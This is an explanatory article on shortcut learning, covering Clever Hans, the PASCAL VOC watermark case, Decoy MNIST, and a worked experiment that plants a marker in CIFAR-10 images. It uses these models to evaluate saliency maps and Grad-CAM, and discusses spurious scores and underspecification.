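# Marked training sets: why classifiers learn a planted cue, and what that shows about explanation tools

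## What is a marked training set, and where does the idea come from?

A marked training set is a collection of ordinary training examples to which an experimenter has added a cue that goes with one of the labels. For example, an experimenter might paste a small white square into the corner of every car photograph before training a program to tell cars from trucks. The square has nothing to do with cars, but it perfectly predicts the label "car" within that collection, so a program that responds only to the square will score as well there as one that recognises the vehicles. Researchers build such sets to find out which rule a learning system picks up. Because they know which cue they planted, they can also use the resulting models to test methods for inspecting trained systems.

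The added cue is called the marker. The intended feature is the property the designer wants the model to use, here the shape of the car. A shortcut is a rule, such as "if there is a white square, answer car", that works on the training data and similar test data but fails when the cue no longer predicts the label. The link between marker and label can be complete, as in this example, or partial, with the square on most cars and a few trucks.

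### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label from a fixed list. Many classifiers compute a probability for each label and return the most likely one. A feature is any property of the input that can affect the result, such as the outline of a roof, the colour of the road or a bright patch in one corner. In older systems, engineers specified the features by hand. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called weights, learns its features from examples during training.

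Training needs a measure of error, which goes by the name of loss. A common choice for classification is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_w(y_n \mid x_n),$$

where $x_n$ is the $n$-th of $N$ training images, $y_n$ is its correct label, and $p_w(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability that the model with weights $w$ gives to that label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label adds about 0.1 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Gradient descent is the usual procedure for lowering the loss. It works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times.

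A model can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them proves little by itself. Developers therefore hold back some examples as a test set and measure accuracy on those. The test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so a good score shows that the model works on new examples of the same kind, but doesn't show which features it uses. If every car in the source has a white square, the cars in the test set have it too, and a model that relies on the square can still score well.

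This differs from overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a 2021 article on software for evaluating genetic mutations, draws this distinction, noting that a misleading pattern throughout the data source can raise both training and test scores, even in a properly trained model.

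A model that relies on the square meets its training objective, although it goes against the designer's intention and people often say it cheats. The formula above contains images, labels and probabilities. No term in it refers to wheels or roofs, or to the grounds for a probability, so responding to the square lowers the loss. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about a detector that had come to depend on watermarks. A model cannot learn that a cue which helps in training will be unwelcome in use, because the designer's knowledge of this is not in the training data.

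### Clever Hans

This behaviour is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to add, read, spell and keep track of the calendar, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the horse's performance in *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907 and in English in 1911.

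Hans had always given his correct answers to questioners who knew them, so Pfungst compared trials with and without that knowledge. He had the horse tap out numbers shown on cards. Hans answered correctly in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of the 49 trials in which nobody present could see the card. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. Pfungst set aside another 11 trials as undecided because the horse strained so hard to see the questioner that he could not tell whether it had succeeded.

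The horse was responding to people's movements. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and the horse began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and the horse stopped. Later accounts, including the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), mention facial expressions, but Pfungst specifically identified the head movement as the signal to stop, and it worked even when the questioner's back was turned to the horse.

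He also produced the cue on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, did not move until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. The blinders had shown that Hans needed to see the questioner, and these tests showed that the questioner's movement alone could determine the answer, even when the correct answer was different. Experimenters who work with marked training sets run the same kind of test when they add the marker to a picture from another class and check whether the classifier's label changes.

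In machine learning, "Clever Hans" now describes models that rely on shortcuts in their training data, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the two ideas as equivalent. Some writers shorten the name to "horse". *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* uses the researcher Sturm's definition of a horse as any system that appears to solve a problem but does not.

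### The horse photographs in PASCAL VOC

One of the best-known cases in machine learning also involves horses. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for twenty kinds of object, and research groups used it for years to compare their systems. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) examined two classifiers on it. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that condenses the statistics of many small image patches into a list of numbers for a simple linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network already trained on a much larger collection of photographs.

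Across all twenty classes, the network had a mean average precision of 72.12%, against 59.99% for the Fisher vector classifier. This score is high when the pictures a model ranks highest for a label belong to that label. On horses the two were almost level, with 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Anyone who compared only the horse scores would have concluded that both had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

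To find out what the scores were based on, Bach and colleagues computed heatmaps, which show how important each part of an input is to the model's output. The network's heatmap was strongest on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's was strongest in the lower left corner of the photograph, where they then found a copyright tag. About one fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, according to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up whose first author is the Bach of the earlier paper. Samek and Müller (2019) write in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the pictures were collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a watermark. Neither the competition's organisers nor its participants noticed the problem for many years.

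When the tag was removed from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When the tag was pasted onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmap, which is open to doubt as proof, because each edit changes one thing and shows the effect. But they only cover individual pictures. To support the claim that the problem affects the whole class, Lapuschkin and colleagues point to averaged heatmaps, which also concentrate in the bottom left.

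Only one horse picture in five had the tag, so the tag alone cannot explain the classifier's score of 80%. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps for horse pictures by similarity and found four patterns. Two centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. A third centred on the horse and its rider, and the fourth on hurdles and similar show-jumping equipment. The classifier therefore relied on several cues, including the tag, and a horse in an empty field with no tag would have been harder for it to recognise than its score suggested.

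The test set did not reveal the problem because it came from the same collection and also contained the tags. Bach and colleagues concluded that, for this class, test error does not predict the quality of the model well. Fisher vectors were not the only method with this weakness. Liznerski and colleagues took a different kind of neural network, which flags unusual images, and trained it to treat these horse pictures as unusual. Its heatmaps also highlighted the watermarks, along with bars and fences. Reports of such behaviour have increased since. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, collects cases from image recognition, language models, finance and medical imaging, where models have used hospital identifiers as cues.

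### Cues planted on purpose

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) provide an early example of a cue planted as an experiment, unlike the watermarks in PASCAL VOC. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, they placed a grey square, four pixels by four, in a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square was $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A zero therefore came with a white square, a three with a light grey one (180) and a nine with one close to black (30). In the test images, the shade was random. They called the result Decoy MNIST. The marker is the square's shade, since every image has a square.

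On ordinary digits, their small network with two hidden layers reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test set. On the decoy digits, it reached 99.6% and 55%. Judged by training accuracy alone, the decoy network would have looked better.

The network's 55% accuracy is evidently the result of using both the square and the digit. A network that used only the square would get roughly one test image in ten right, since the shades there carry no information, and one that used only the digit should stay near 96%. Part of the reason, according to Ross and colleagues, is that the decoy rule is not especially simple, as it requires telling ten shades of grey apart, and the digits are not especially hard.

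The drop in accuracy also varies with the set-up. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reused the idea with squares in all four corners and a different type of network. Accuracy fell from 98.7% without decoys to 72.5% with them. The two experiments differ in so many ways that the gap between 55% and 72.5% can't be attributed to any one difference.

Ross and colleagues used the same method on a table of numbers. They joined the records of 100 breast tumours to the records of 100 iris flowers, so that each diagnosis always appeared with a different species. A network trained on the combined table classified 92% of new records correctly. When they removed the four flower measurements from the test records, accuracy dropped to 81%.

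In a third data set, of tiny coloured images, either of two rules was enough to classify every image correctly. In every image of one class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row were all different colours. Images of the other class met neither condition. The network learned the corner rule each time the experimenters restarted training from fresh random weights, although they could get it to learn the other rule by penalising its dependence on the corners.

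Their main purpose was to repair the network, so they added a term to the loss that penalised it for sensitivity to regions a person had declared irrelevant. With the squares declared irrelevant, test accuracy on the decoy digits returned to the level for ordinary ones. They also used the decoy network to check two explanation tools, which are methods meant to show what a trained model bases its output on. Both tools pointed to the square in an image of a seven that the network had labelled a three.

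That check requires a list of the features the model uses, which the PASCAL VOC researchers did not have. Nobody has such a list for a model trained on natural photographs. If a heatmap highlights a patch of grass, the model may depend on grass or the heatmap may be wrong, and there is no answer key to show which. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes the planted fault as the ground truth for such evaluations. It traces the practice of showing people a model with a known fault back at least to 2016, when Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin used one to test whether explanations helped people spot the fault.

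A model may not use a planted marker, since the data may already contain an easier rule. Idahl and colleagues therefore recommend checking, before testing any explanation tool, whether the model does substantially worse on original, unmarked examples than a model trained on the original data. If it does, the experimenter knows at least one feature the model uses and can grade an explanation tool against it.

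## What does one complete experiment look like?

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a small, complete experiment. The steps are to plant a marker in a set of photographs, train one network with the marker and one without, compare their accuracy, and check whether two explanation tools point to the marker. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. The networks learn to tell cats from automobiles, with 300 training images of each.

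### The two models

Both models are small convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches the filter. The results form a grid called a feature map. Birchfield's network has two convolutional layers. Between them, a pooling step halves the width and height of each feature map by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. After the second layer, another pooling step reduces each of the 16 feature maps to a single number. The network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which determines whether it labels the image cat or automobile.

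Birchfield trained one model on the ordinary photographs and a second on a marked copy of the training set. To make the marked copy, Birchfield put a white square in the top-left corner of every automobile photograph and left the cat photographs unmarked. The square is five pixels by five, so it covers 25 of the image's 1,024 pixels. It stands in for a feature that happens to go with one class, such as a watermark or a quirk of one camera. Birchfield then measured the accuracy of both models on clean test images and on a marked version of the test set.

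| Model | Clean test images | Marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the marker | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The ordinary model is the control. It had no chance to learn the square, so its three-point loss measures the harm done by painting over a corner of the picture. The other model gains 35 points from the same change.

### What the accuracy figures imply

The chapter does not specify which test images had the square, but the 98% result implies that only the automobiles did, as in training. If the cats had also had it, a model that labels every image with a white square "automobile" would have got most of the cats wrong and scored near 50%.

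It is also possible to work out roughly how many clean automobiles the marker-trained model recognised, assuming that the test set has as many cats as automobiles. Its overall accuracy is then the average of its accuracy on the two classes. If it classified every clean cat correctly, it must have recognised 26% of the clean automobiles, because

$$\frac{100\% + 26\%}{2} = 63\%.$$

The marked test set narrows this down. Its cats have no square, so they are the same pictures as before. To average 98% on this set, the model must have got at least 96% of the cats right, which means it recognised between 26% and 30% of the clean automobiles. By the same arithmetic, the ordinary model recognised at least 73% of them. These are inferences from the published percentages, not results that Birchfield reports.

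A model that used only the square would have labelled every clean photograph a cat and scored 50%. This model scored somewhat higher, so it had also learned something about automobiles. Similarly, the network that Ross and colleagues trained on decoy digits had learned something about digits. The model recognised 70 more of every 100 automobiles with the square than without it.

### How the two heatmaps work

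The comparison above requires someone who knows about the square and can make test sets with and without it. Heatmaps are supposed to help people who don't know about the square, and Birchfield tried two kinds of heatmap.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the gradient saliency map. They start from a model whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel counts. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates its score $S_c$ for class $c$:

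$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

To make the map, one runs the image through the network, takes the score for the class, and works backwards to find how fast the score changes with each pixel. Training uses the same backward calculation, except that there it gives the change for each weight. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the map keeps the largest of the three derivatives and ignores their signs:

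$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\,\lvert w_{ij,k}\rvert .$$

A bright spot on this map is a place where a small change in the picture would change the score a lot, even if that place contributed little to the score. Suppose the score for "automobile" is $5m + 2r$, where $m$ is the brightness of the corner and $r$ measures how much the middle of the picture resembles a car. In a photograph with a black corner, $m$ is zero, so the corner adds nothing to the score. But the derivative with respect to $m$ is still 5, so the map is brightest at the corner.

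Birchfield takes the derivative of the raw score and asks readers, as an exercise, to try the probability instead. With only one score, switching to the probability wouldn't move the peak, because by the chain rule it multiplies the value at every pixel by the same number.

The other tool is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. The method computes the derivative of the score at every position of every feature map. It then averages these derivatives over each map, which gives one weight per map:

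$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because they want only evidence for the class, and negative values probably belong to some other class in the picture.

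The result is coarse. The grid has 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, the two large networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mention, and software then stretches it to the size of the photograph. Birchfield's network pools once before its last convolutional layer, so its grid should have 16 by 16 cells. If its filters are five wide, as they are in the earlier chapter that introduces the design, each cell depends on a patch of up to 14 by 14 pixels, which is nearly half the width of the picture and much larger than the planted square.

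Averaging the derivatives can also put the peak of the explanation in the wrong place. Suppose a network has two feature maps of three cells each, with the values (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4), and it adds the largest value of each map. The score is 8, and all of it comes from the outer cells. Grad-CAM weights both maps equally and adds them, which gives values proportional to (4, 6, 4). The peak is in the middle cell, which had no effect on the score.

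*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identifies this weakness and proposes multiplying each value by its own derivative before adding, which gives (4, 0, 4) in the example. The paper also proves that the two methods agree when the network averages each of its last feature maps and then applies a single layer of weights. The network in Birchfield's earlier chapter keeps the maximum of each map instead of the average. If the cat and automobile network does the same, the proof does not cover it.

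In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show that the problem can occur in a fully trained network of realistic size. They permanently cut the connections through which the bottom 24% of the picture could affect the output. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the correct label was still among the network's five highest-scoring labels 87.0% of the time (its top-5 accuracy). Grad-CAM nevertheless gave positive values to parts of the picture that could not have affected the result.

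### Where the peaks fell

Birchfield knew exactly where the square was, so nobody had to judge the heatmaps by eye. Birchfield found the highest point of each heatmap and counted how often it lay within the square's 25 pixels. A randomly placed peak would fall there about 2.4% of the time.

| Model | Test images | Saliency map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
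| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

Both tools did well on marked images. The marker-trained model's heatmaps nearly always peaked on the square. The ordinary model's heatmaps never did, although the square was probably the most conspicuous thing in many of the pictures, so the tools don't simply highlight any bright patch with sharp edges.

The results on clean images are harder to interpret. These images had no square, yet 92% of the Grad-CAM peaks and 56% of the saliency peaks were in the top-left corner, where it would have been. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, arguing that averaging over a feature map smooths out single-pixel noise and makes it the more trustworthy detector when the marker is absent. But a higher percentage is better only if the corner is the right answer for a clean image, and a tool that always pointed to that corner would score 100%.

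There is a good case that a map should highlight the corner even when the square is missing. In the training set, every photograph without a square was a cat, so the square's absence was also evidence. The marker-trained model classified at least 70% of the clean automobiles as cats, and the missing square is the best available explanation for those mistakes. Highlighting the corner of such a picture would be correct in the sense that changing the corner would change the model's classification.

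The peak could also reflect other pictures in the training set. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other held a fixed pattern with no information. The digit was on top in a random half of the images. Their networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern rarely changed the answer, but the gradient maps still highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

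They call this feature leakage, meaning the map for one image also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images. They also proved it can happen in an idealised network with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. If leakage explains the peaks on Birchfield's clean images, the heatmap is still a useful warning about the model but a poor explanation of why a particular photograph got its label.

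Birchfield suggests that the model's internal workings are anchored to the corner, whatever the picture shows there. This is hard to reconcile with the network's design, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere and the last pooling step discards position. In the earlier chapter, Birchfield trained such a network to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of the image, and it was 100% accurate on shapes near the corners, even though no training image had shapes there. A filter for white squares should therefore work anywhere in the picture.

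The corner may be special because it touches the border of the image. Networks of this kind usually surround the picture with zeros so that filters can reach the edge, and a filter that responds to a white patch with zeros above and to the left of it would also respond to other bright top-left corners. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by moving the square to the middle of the picture and checking whether the model still predicts "automobile".

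Blank maps could also count as hits, though only for Grad-CAM. If every value in a map is negative, the ReLU step sets the whole map to zero and it has no peak. NumPy, the numerical library the book uses, returns the first position when all values in a grid are equal. That position is the top-left corner, which would count as a hit. The chapter does not report whether any maps were blank.

The table has no row for the ordinary model on clean images, and that row would help to choose between these explanations. The ordinary model's 0% on marked images suggests that its heatmaps do not usually peak in the corner, but this is not quite the same test, because the square had replaced whatever was in the corner before.

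The numbers also come from a small teaching example. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percent, which would fit a test set of 200 images, and the ordinary model's three-point drop would then be a net change of six images. The heatmap percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit as few as 25 images. Birchfield gives no averages over repeated training runs for this experiment, and writes in the preface that an AI model distilled the book from course notes that AI had also written. Most of these doubts do not undermine a gap of 35 points. The difference between 56% and 92% is less secure, and it would be unwise to rank the two tools by it.

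### Proving reliance by changing the input

Editing the picture gives stronger evidence than a heatmap does, as with the copyright tag in the horse photographs. An experimenter can remove the marker from pictures that have it, add it to pictures of another class, or keep the marker and swap the object.

Removal is the weakest of these. A model that has learned both the square and the shape of a car may still predict "automobile" when the square is gone, because the car is still there. Adding the square to a picture of a cat makes the two cues indicate different classes, so the prediction shows which cue has more influence.

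Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the addition test into a number, the spurious score, so that they could be sure of a model's fault before testing explanation tools on it. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model assigns to an unmarked input $x$, $x^{+m}$ for the same input with marker $m$ added, and $j$ for the class that went with the marker in training. The score is

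$$\mathrm{SC}_{m,j}(f) = P_{\,x:\,f(x)\neq j}\big[f(x^{+m}) = j\big].$$

The score is the share of unmarked inputs that move to the marker's class when the marker is added, counting only inputs that the model does not already assign to that class. If a model puts 120 clean photographs in classes other than "car" and reclassifies 108 of them as "car" when the square is added, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treat a model with a score above 0.85 as relying on the marker. They call a model normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and for each of the three markers they tried. A model in between gets neither label, which keeps doubtful cases out of their comparison.

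Birchfield's percentages give part of this score. Of every 100 clean automobiles, the marker-trained model labeled between 70 and 74 as cats, and adding the square corrected at least 70 of those. The score on automobiles alone is therefore about 0.95 or higher. The chapter has no figures for cats with a square, which make up more than half of the pictures that count toward the score. For the whole score to reach 0.85, the square would have to change the model's answer from "cat" to "automobile" on roughly three quarters of the cats. That seems likely, but the accuracy table would look the same for a model that answers "automobile" only when a picture contains both a white square and something faintly like a car.

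The score only counts changes of label, so a marker that raises the probability of "car" from 5% to 45% without changing the answer adds nothing to it. It is also reliable only if the edit changes nothing except the marker. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) discusses this problem for software that detects synthetic speech. Adding a stretch without speech to a recording leaves the traces of the speech generator intact, so a drop in accuracy points to a shortcut. Filtering out some frequencies can hide those traces, so a drop may only mean that the detector has lost evidence it was right to use. For planted squares, a control model trained without them shows how much damage the edit does by itself, which is why the top row of Birchfield's accuracy table matters.

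Planting several cues at once makes the test harder to interpret. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 images. When the experimenters reversed one cue, accuracy mostly stayed at 93% or above, because three cues that still agreed outweighed it. Reversing two cues together exposed the networks' reliance on them. Testing each cue separately would have wrongly suggested that the networks hardly used any of them. The experimenters also did the swap, in which they replaced the object with one from the other class, left the cues in place, and counted how often the network's answer followed the object.

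### Why a planted marker may go unused

Idahl and colleagues recommend an adoption check that compares the model with an ordinary one on the original data. In Birchfield's experiment, the marker-trained model scored 63.0% on clean images and the ordinary one 86.5%, a clear difference of 23.5 points. This check is easier to run than the spurious score because it needs no new images. But it is less specific, because a model that trained badly for an unrelated reason would also score lower on the original data.

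The accuracy comparison has to cover the examples that contain the planted cue. Idahl and colleagues, who call planted cues decoys, made one by deleting every negative sentence that contained the word "movie" from a collection of film-review sentences, so that the word appeared only in positive ones. They then trained BERT, a language model, on what was left. On test sentences with the word "movie", its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about what guessing would give. But fewer than 3.3% of the sentences were affected. If the share was similar in the test set, getting every one of those sentences wrong would have lowered overall accuracy by only about three points. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy might have concluded that the decoy had failed.

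Idahl and colleagues describe a decoy's strength with three quantities. Applicability is the number of examples that contain the decoy. Coverage is that number as a share of the whole data set. Among the examples that contain the decoy, productivity is the share that have the most common label, so it is 1 when the decoy always appears with one class. Birchfield's square has an applicability of 300, a coverage of 0.5 and a productivity of 1. The "movie" decoy also has a productivity of 1, but its coverage is below 0.033.

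A good decoy, in their view, should be adoptable. It should either be more superficial than the rules already in the original data or predict the label much better. Otherwise the model may keep using an existing rule, and nothing in training would push it to switch. The decoy should also occur often enough for the model to learn it as a general rule, and the model must be able to represent it. A program that only counts the words in a sentence cannot learn a decoy that depends on their order. For images, the marker's size and brightness also matter, and Birchfield suggests shrinking or dimming the square as an exercise.

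They also want decoys to be natural, which the white square is not. Their example of an unnatural decoy comes from an earlier data set, which had the word "text" at a random place in every positive sentence and "video" in every negative one. This produced sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". A person who reads a few of these will notice the decoy without any explanation tool, so an experiment with human participants would not show whether the tool had helped. Naturalness matters much less when a program compares the peak of a heatmap with a known position, as in Birchfield's experiment. Naturalness and adoptability can conflict, since the easiest cues for a model to learn are often easy for people to spot.

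Many training programs randomly crop and mirror the pictures to create variety, which can cut off a marker square in the corner or move it to the other side. *Peel, Don't Whack* avoids this by cropping and mirroring the object first and drawing the cues afterwards.

Models that do adopt a marker rely on it to different degrees. In *ICON decomposition* (2026), experimenters inserted the outline of a microscope lens into skin images at different rates and trained networks on them. The more often the outline appeared, the more the network relied on it as a sign of melanoma.

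*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports a similar experiment with horses and zebras, in which the watermark appeared on zebra pictures. At a watermarking rate of 25%, accuracy differed by only 3.6 points between clean and watermarked test images. At higher rates the gap grew to 50 points, and at that point the model classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every picture without one as a horse. The heatmaps changed much less over that range. At 25%, the watermark's average rank in the heatmaps was already between second and third among the twelve kinds of image segment the experimenters compared.

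According to the paper, this suggests that heatmaps can reveal a reliance too slight to show up in accuracy. But the heatmaps might instead have exaggerated a cue that the model hardly used at that rate. Pasting the watermark onto images of horses and counting how many the model then classified as zebras would help show which explanation is right.

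## Why does the training objective accept the marker as an answer?

A training objective can favour one rule over another only if the two rules produce different losses, and with a perfect marker they may not. Suppose that every car photograph in a training set has a white square and no cat photograph does. Let $f$ be a rule that depends only on the shape of the object and gives the correct label probability 0.99. Let $g$ be a rule that depends only on the square, giving "car" probability 0.99 if the square is there and "cat" probability 0.99 if it is not. The two rules have the same output for every training image, so they have the same cross-entropy loss, $L(f) = L(g)$. This is true of any loss that depends only on outputs and labels, so switching to squared error would not help.

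The rules also tie on any held-out test set marked in the same way, however large it is. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put this in general form. For a data source $p$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, they define the set

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every rule the model can represent and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the average loss of rule $f$ over the source. All members of this set make nearly the same predictions on new data from the source, so such data give no reason to choose one member over another. In their example, all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds would both be perfect.

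Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: the network could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer matched the label, so it had learned the location rule. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the training data contained nothing to indicate that shape was the intended feature.

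### Underspecification

The general name for this situation is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a whole training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average length of an infection $D$. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 1.3 per day with one-day infections gives a growth rate of 0.3, as does a transmission rate of 0.4 with ten-day infections. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the equations imply that about 3% of the population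 is infected at the peak in the first and about 40% in the second. They found that the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure, an arbitrary choice, determined which forecast the model produced.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts a trait can use any one of them in place of the others. The researchers built 1,000 models to predict the pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants, from the records of mostly British patients. The models performed about equally well on other British patients, but their performance varied far more on non-British patients. A model's rank on the British patients barely predicted its rank on the non-British ones (a correlation of 0.135).

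Underspecification explains why training can produce a model that relies on the marker, but not why it so often does. D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice among equally good models as arbitrary, but in marked training sets it is often very regular. When Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny coloured images that either of two rules could classify perfectly, it learned the rule based on the corners every time they restarted training. If the loss is the same for both rules, something else must favour one of them, and the order in which gradient descent learns features is an obvious candidate.

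### When the marker is only partly reliable

The tie disappears if some examples go against the marker. Suppose that 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures have a watermark, the proportions that Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used to test heatmaps. Now the marker is a piece of evidence with a definite weight, and Bayes' rule gives the weight. If $x$ is the picture without its watermark and $m$ means that the watermark is present, then

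$$\ln\frac{P(\text{dog}\mid x,m)}{P(\text{cat}\mid x,m)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{dog}\mid x)}{P(\text{cat}\mid x)} + \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "dog", which is zero when the two labels are equally likely. The watermark adds $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and its absence subtracts the same amount.

Suppose 1,000 pictures look 70% like a cat, meaning that 700 are cats and 300 are dogs. The watermark is on 140 of the cats and 240 of the dogs. Of the 380 pictures with a watermark, 240 (about 63%) are dogs, so the best prediction for such a picture is "dog", even though it looks more like a cat. Of the 620 without a watermark, only 60 (about 10%) are dogs.

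The calculation assumes that there are as many dogs as cats, so the odds are even before anyone looks at the picture. With unequal classes, the watermark would still add $\ln 4$, but the starting odds would change. The calculation also assumes that, within each class, the watermark is independent of what the picture looks like. If the experimenter put it mostly on the clearest dogs, or if it covered their ears, the two pieces of evidence would overlap and adding them would be wrong.

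Training with cross-entropy targets the probability of the label given the input in the training distribution, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. On the 380 pictures above, a model that ignores the watermark and predicts "dog" with a probability of 30% has an average loss of 0.89. A model that predicts 63% has a loss of 0.66, the lowest possible if it gives every picture the same prediction.

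### Justified and excess reliance

Some reliance on a marker is therefore statistically correct for the training distribution. We call this justified reliance, and anything beyond it excess reliance. Only excess reliance needs a cause beyond the data and the loss.

The more ambiguous the pictures are, the more reliance on the watermark is justified. If a picture looks 99% like a cat, the watermark only raises the probability of "dog" from 1% to about 4%. Adding the 80/20 watermark changes the best answer from "cat" to "dog" only for pictures that look between 20% and 80% like a dog. If one picture in twenty is that ambiguous and the rest are split evenly between clear cats and clear dogs, a perfect predictor would have a spurious score of about 0.1. A model trained on the same pictures that scored above 0.85, Adebayo and colleagues' threshold for treating a model as relying on a marker, would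 be relying on it far more than the data justify.

D'Amour and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of failure. In a structural failure, the model that predicts best in training has to use the misleading cue. Their example is software for diagnosing skin cancer from photographs in which doctors had drawn on the skin around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink adds information. In an underspecified failure, the image contains enough information to get the label right, so the best predictor doesn't need the cue.

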